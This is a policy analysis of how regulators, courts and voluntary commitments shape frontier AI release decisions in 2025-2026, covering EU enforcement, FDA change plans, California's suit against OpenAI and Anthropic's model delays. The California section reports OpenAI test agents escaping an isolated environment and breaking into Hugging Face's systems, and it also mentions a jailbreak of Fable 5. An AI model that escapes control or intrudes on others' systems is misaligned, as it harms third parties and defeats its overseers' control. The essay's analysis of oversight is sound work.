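The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

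The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion. In the worked example, that would be more than enough to make the rule hold in both failing cases.

A provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and under the Code it normally sends its report on the model by the time of release. The Commission can act quickly only if it already knows what to look for. If a provider has published a model's weights, a recall can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

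Breaking the Code doesn't automatically violate the Act either, because a company may comply in another way. Meta, for example, declined to sign the Code, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it manages the risks.

### Agreeing on the limits with a regulator

Under US rules for medical devices, a regulator must accept a company's rule for releasing updates before the company can rely on it. For example, a company that sells an AI tool for reading scans may want to retrain it every few months. Ordinarily, a significant change requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, the law has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again.

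In its guidance, the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the changes the company intends to make, a plan for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan includes the data, the performance measures and the results that count as a pass. The assessment includes how the changes might affect one another.

A plan for a tool that detects collapsed lungs might require each retrained version to catch at least 90 percent of cases, and to fall no more than 2 percentage points below the authorised version, on scans that the company hasn't used for training. If the authorised version catches 94 percent, a retrained version must catch at least 92 percent. One that catches 91 percent fails, even though it meets the fixed minimum of 90 percent. The company can't then lower the limit to 90 percent without the FDA's agreement, because that would be a significant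 change to the plan. If it sells the failed version anyway, it is selling an unauthorised device, and the FDA can seek a court order to stop it.

The 2022 law also limits how far the baseline can drift. Companies often get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA originally reviewed, so a series of small losses in performance under the plan can't lower the standard for the next company's device. The standard can still drift over several full applications, because each newly authorised device can become a baseline.

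Change control plans appeal to AI developers because they save time. The regulator reviews the rule once and the company applies it many times, so reviewers needn't fall behind as new models come out.

The comparison has limits, though, because a lung scanner has one purpose and doctors can establish which patients really had a collapsed lung. Nobody can check a biological-weapons test against a record of real attacks, and that is only one of the many uses of a general-purpose model that would need testing. The FDA also authorises only changes that a company can describe beforehand, while the next generation of AI models may have abilities that its developer didn't predict. Such plans would therefore suit updates to an existing model or its safeguards better than a new flagship model.

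### Federal testing in the United States

No federal regulator in the United States has a comparable role for general-purpose AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers, and it made new agreements in May 2026. Its parent agency develops standards and measurements and has no power to license products. If CAISI finds a danger before a release, it can warn the developer, but the developer decides what to do.

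A federal order followed in June. A president can use an order to direct federal agencies, but only Congress could create a general power to forbid private companies to release AI models. The government has not published the order's framework for testing. Secrecy may be justified where the tests concern weapons, but it prevents outsiders from holding a developer to a threshold or knowing whether the framework has one.

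At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed what the White House called an accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. According to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the accord as signed creates no legally binding rules.

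None of the three arrangements therefore gives the government a clear power to stop a release, but they can still affect one. A company that ignored a warning from CAISI would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't known of the danger, and federal agencies could refuse to buy the model. A public promise of external audits can also have legal consequences, even if the accord itself has none, because general laws against deception apply to voluntary promises.

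### Liability for public promises

California's largest case against an AI developer relies on such laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California opened an investigation in August. It served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

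*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but stolen data would have to be worth $1 billion to qualify. Developers must follow their published frameworks however much harm results, so a developer could breach SB 53 in an incident that it didn't have to report.

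The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

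OpenAI disputes how the state has presented these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The older laws may be more powerful than SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. The unfair competition law limits civil penalties to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 misled customers, the maximum would be $250 million, 250 times the limit for one violation of SB 53. Other states have taken a similar approach. The Associated Press (2026) reports that a Florida suit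 accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that its product was safe.

However, a case of this kind begins after the harm and may take years. The Hugging Face attack also happened during testing, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented it. Bonta has since sought more direct power over AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a proposal for "speed limits" on AI's advance.

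#### Statements to investors

Securities law protects a narrower group, investors, but can be very strict. If the filing for a public share sale contains a materially false statement or omits something important, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. US law protects many honest forecasts by companies, but the statutory protection excludes those made for a first public share sale.

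This gave Anthropic a reason to declare in its 10 November filing that it had met its AI research threshold. But securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, not for taking risks, so a company that accurately warns investors it may release dangerous models has met its obligation to them.

Investors have also had trouble enforcing general promises of good conduct. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics rules. The court held that the ethics code was "aspirational", so publishing it was not a claim that everyone was following it. Courts might treat a safety framework full of phrases such as "we aim to" the same way.

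Companies can even be sued for keeping a promise of restraint, since the plaintiffs in September's antitrust case also built their complaint from public statements. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to make as few specific public commitments as possible.

### Why penalties can reward vague rules

SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking its own rule but lets it decide how precise the rule is. Imagine two developers with equally good safety practices. One promises to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent on a named test. The other promises to hold back any model whose risk it judges unacceptable. Suppose each would depart from its rule in one release out of ten, and a proven breach costs $100 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If the state could prove 90 percent of breaches of the exact rule but only 10 percent of breaches of the vague one, the expected costs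 per release are:

| Rule | Breach costs $100 million | Breach costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = $9 million | $90 million |
| Vague | 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = $1 million | $10 million |
| Saving from being vague | $8 million | $80 million |

*Invented figures.*

If the penalty for breaking a rule increases tenfold, developers gain ten times as much from writing the rule vaguely enough to avoid the penalty. The increase may still be worthwhile because higher penalties discourage breaches, but it works much better if the law also controls how developers write their rules.

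It is unclear how strongly developers have responded to this incentive. Google DeepMind replaced several definite commitments with looser ones in September 2025, the month California enacted SB 53, but the law may not have been the reason, since developers had been loosening their frameworks before any such law existed. Because SB 53's penalties are so low, its effect on the wording of frameworks should be modest unless companies fear the reputational damage or lawsuits that a finding of breach could bring.

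Legislators could require a minimum level of detail, as the early draft of SB 53 did for testing procedures. A regulator could refuse to accept an unclear rule, as the FDA can with a change control plan. Courts could also read an ambiguous term against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. This principle would have favoured the stricter reading in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and given OpenAI a reason to fix the wording before the release. But courts tend to be reluctant to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule, so legislators would probably have to write the principle into the law.

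## Release decisions of 2025 and 2026 and what the commitments contributed

Courts have had little time to apply the laws on safety frameworks, so the best evidence of what release rules achieve comes from the decisions developers made in 2025 and 2026. Some developers made significant sacrifices to hold models back, while others released models before publishing the safety reports that outsiders expected.

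### Models held back

A written threshold called for only one of the main restrictions of 2026.

| Decision | Date | Stated reason | Did a written threshold require it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its Mythos-class models from the general public | February to June 2026 | Safeguards against cyberattacks were not strong enough | No, its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks | Part of a lead of several months |
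| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | A government order | No, the order relied on export controls | 19 days without its newest models |
| OpenAI pauses part of its work on Astra | August 2026 | It could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | Yes, and the framework called for a fuller halt | Delay to work that did not meet the new security controls |
| Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Disclosed 30 November 2026 | Safety and security had to keep up with development | Apparently not | Too early to measure |
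| Anthropic delays its next training run | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | A higher standard of security and alignment | Apparently not | At least six weeks |

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's explanation that the company first had to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks, which took until June. Until then, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners who protect computer systems, so defenders had a head start. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

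Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss was probably real, although he was answering a critic and so had a reason to make it look large. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If GLM-5.3 took about eight months to catch up, Anthropic spent half of its lead over that model waiting.

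Anthropic also decided for itself when to end the wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards may have improved quickly, or Anthropic may have lowered its standard. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards and found them substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. That comparison uses older models as the baseline, but a more capable model may need better safeguards than any of them had, and Anthropic had not published a minimum standard specifying how much better.

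### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew both it and Mythos 5 three days later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

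Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and InfoQ cites reports that Amazon's security team had alerted the White House to it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw included only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

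Anthropic's argument was partly about marginal risk, since it compared Fable 5 with what attackers could already use. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected the comparison or knew something that Anthropic didn't. A release rule could set in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify suspending a model. For example, a developer could promise to suspend a model within 24 hours of confirming a universal jailbreak, and to fix a narrow one within 14 days while keeping the model available.

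The order is weak evidence of how a government would enforce a safety threshold, because Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

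The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. The federal testing agreements give officials no power to stop a release, but in this case export law had much the same effect within hours.

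### The pause and the delay of November

Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed a pause on the general release of new advanced models and a delay in training a model that doesn't exist yet. Some headlines conflated the two restrictions.

The release pause had probably done Anthropic little harm by the time Amodei disclosed it. Anthropic had published its system card for Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, 69 days after the one for Mythos 5.1. At that pace, the next Mythos model would have been due around 17 January. Outsiders can estimate the harm only if Anthropic goes well past that date without releasing it.

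Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay is nearly half of it.

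Anthropic also made changes that are harder to reverse. Nolan reports that the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

The shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a loss. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so one day's movement is weak evidence.

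One measure in the essay is closer to a release rule. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Outsiders know the criterion and the length of the wait, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei wants the industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

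### Reports that came late or not at all

Several developers released models in 2025 before publishing how they had tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March and published a short model card, its report on the model's abilities and safety, on 16 April. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and had planned to publish the card once the model was generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

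OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published results that readers could check.

When a report is published late, people use the model before anyone outside the developer can challenge its conclusions. The testing itself may still have been done on time.

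Google and OpenAI both argued that their promises did not cover the releases in question, and OpenAI had the better case. The voluntary commitments both companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful overall than any on the market. GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside this definition because OpenAI already had models that were better at reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model and led a prominent public ranking, so labeling it "experimental" did little to change what the release meant for the public. OpenAI made a similar argument about coverage in the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

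A developer could prevent most of these disputes by promising to publish its test results before anyone except its staff and testers can use a model, whatever it calls the release.

### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues examined compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024. The eight commitments included testing models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

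| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest-scoring company | 83 percent |
| Average of all 16 companies | 54 percent |
| Apple, the lowest-scoring company | 13 percent |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17 percent |

The average company therefore earned about 16 of the 30 points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, all at least 60 percent. On the three indicators for protecting model weights, the 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points, and eleven of them earned none.

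These scores probably understate what companies did. The companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so a promise to protect weights barely applied to them.

A high score, on the other hand, may be poor evidence that a company releases models carefully. Supporting education for students and workers earned as many points as having outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities. The commitments also contained no thresholds, so even a company with full marks could have released any model it had tested, whatever the results.

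The Seoul commitments set a clearer task, but only twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework 19 months after the deadline.

Neither figure measures how much the promises changed what companies did. A company that had always tested its models would earn the same points as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports on what they have done to fulfil a commitment, for instance six months after making it. They hope these reports would also help show whether the commitment changed what companies did.

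### What might have happened anyway

It is also unclear whether safety commitments caused the delays of 2026. Anthropic had reasons to hold back Mythos even without a safety policy. A model that finds thousands of serious software flaws could have helped criminals attack Anthropic's own customers, and the company would have faced lawsuits and public anger.

The possible explanations for the training delay in November overlap even more. Anthropic had just become a public company, several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan also describes rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography. Such findings would make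 stolen model weights more dangerous, which is a reason to improve security first. However, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

The delay may also have been less of a change of plan than it seemed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its time and computing power for later stages of training, as in its normal cycle. Another commenter thought an insider would expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could help settle the question by comparing the schedules from before and after the decision, if Anthropic let them see both.

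Anthropic's policy could have contributed to the delay without requiring it. On 10 November, the company declared that its threshold for AI research had been met, and the policy links that threshold to further work on security. Amodei gave better security for the model's weights as one of his two main reasons for the delay. The timing is consistent with the policy having contributed, but he described the higher standard as something Anthropic had recently decided to require, which sounds more like a new decision than the application of an existing rule.

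#### A rule can work without causing a delay

If a rule leads a developer to prepare safeguards early, outsiders may see no delay at all. Suppose a developer starts building safeguards in month s, needs b months to finish them, and has a model ready in month m. If it waits for the safeguards, the release is late by

s + b − m

months, or not at all if this is zero or less. With a model ready in month 12 and safeguards that take nine months, the results are:

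| Work on safeguards starts | Safeguards ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 12 | None |
| Month 8 | Month 17 | 5 months |
| Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |

*Invented figures.*

A rule that leads the developer to start in month 3 has done more good than one that blocks the release of a finished model, but it leaves less evidence of its effect.

Anthropic's policy had a threshold for biological weapons and described the safeguards that a model above it would need, and the filters were ready when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. The policy had neither for cyberattacks, and Anthropic held back the Mythos-class models for four months. Two cases can't show that the policy caused the difference. Mythos may have become good at hacking sooner than Anthropic expected. Cyber safeguards may also be harder to build, because defending software looks much like attacking it.

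#### Did the policy force Anthropic to build its filters?

This makes Anthropic's claim that its policy acted as a "forcing function" fairly plausible. The company had written the requirement well before it had a model that needed the filters, so staff working on them could argue that a launch depended on their work. The filters also had a commercial cost. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. Without a commitment, Anthropic could more easily have decided that a weaker filter was good enough.

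Still, the main evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that wrote the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards against biological misuse within about three months of Anthropic. Their own frameworks may have prompted them to do so, but all three companies also faced similar legal risks, had staff who worried about the same dangers, and were building models with similar abilities. A better test would compare them with an equally advanced developer that had no framework.

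The policy was less effective when safeguards were more burdensome. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before the standard first applied. It never built the protection against state-backed attackers that Karnofsky thought would require a pause of up to several years, and instead removed that requirement from its commitments. The policy seems to have sped up a safeguard that was practical for Anthropic to build, but it didn't make the company build one that would have kept it from competing.

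As evidence of restraint, Amodei lists nine decisions that he says made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic, and his November essay cites this record in support of the company's overall strategy. The list shows that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices, but not how often, because it leaves out the times when the company put revenue or its competitive lead first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases outside pressure forces its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a clear example of outside pressure, whether or not it was the right decision.

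### Delays without a commitment to delay

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause, and nearly all of its restraint that year came afterwards. This timing doesn't show that removing the commitment helped, because the models of 2026 were much more capable than earlier ones and there were more reasons to delay them under any policy. The old commitment would not have determined what to do about Mythos, because Anthropic was still assessing whether to set a threshold for cyberattacks when it dropped them from the policy.

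Judgement arguably worked where the rules did not. Anthropic's written thresholds would have allowed it to release Mythos months earlier with its biological filters on, but its staff recognised a danger that the policy didn't cover and waited. In November, Anthropic again went further than its policy seems to have required. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. People who distrust fixed rules can point out that the old commitment might have put Anthropic under more pressure to deny crossing a threshold.

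But nobody can tell from this what Anthropic will do next time. The company chose when to begin each delay and what would justify ending it. If a rival releases a much better model in early January, Anthropic can decide that its security and alignment have improved enough to end a delay. It would not have to amend its policy to do so, and outsiders would have no published standard by which to dispute the decision.

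The lengths of the delays are also consistent with competition having an effect. Anthropic waited four months when, by Amodei's account, it had a lead of several months. In November he described American rivals as close together, and the company committed to six weeks. Many other things differed between the two cases, but a company that relies on its own judgement can be expected to wait less when waiting hurts it more. Six weeks is also much shorter than the pause Karnofsky feared. But Anthropic could always have amended the old policy to avoid that pause, so six weeks may still be longer than any delay the old rule would have produced in practice.

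Amodei does not want to leave release decisions entirely to companies. He proposed a law that would block them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic could make its own delay easier to check without waiting for a law. Before training begins, it could give its embedded evaluators a dated list of the results it wants to see first. The list might include an exercise in which outside attackers fail to reach the model's weights, and a maximum rate of misbehaviour for the current model on a named set of tests. Anthropic could still start training if it missed one of these, but the evaluators would know and could report it.
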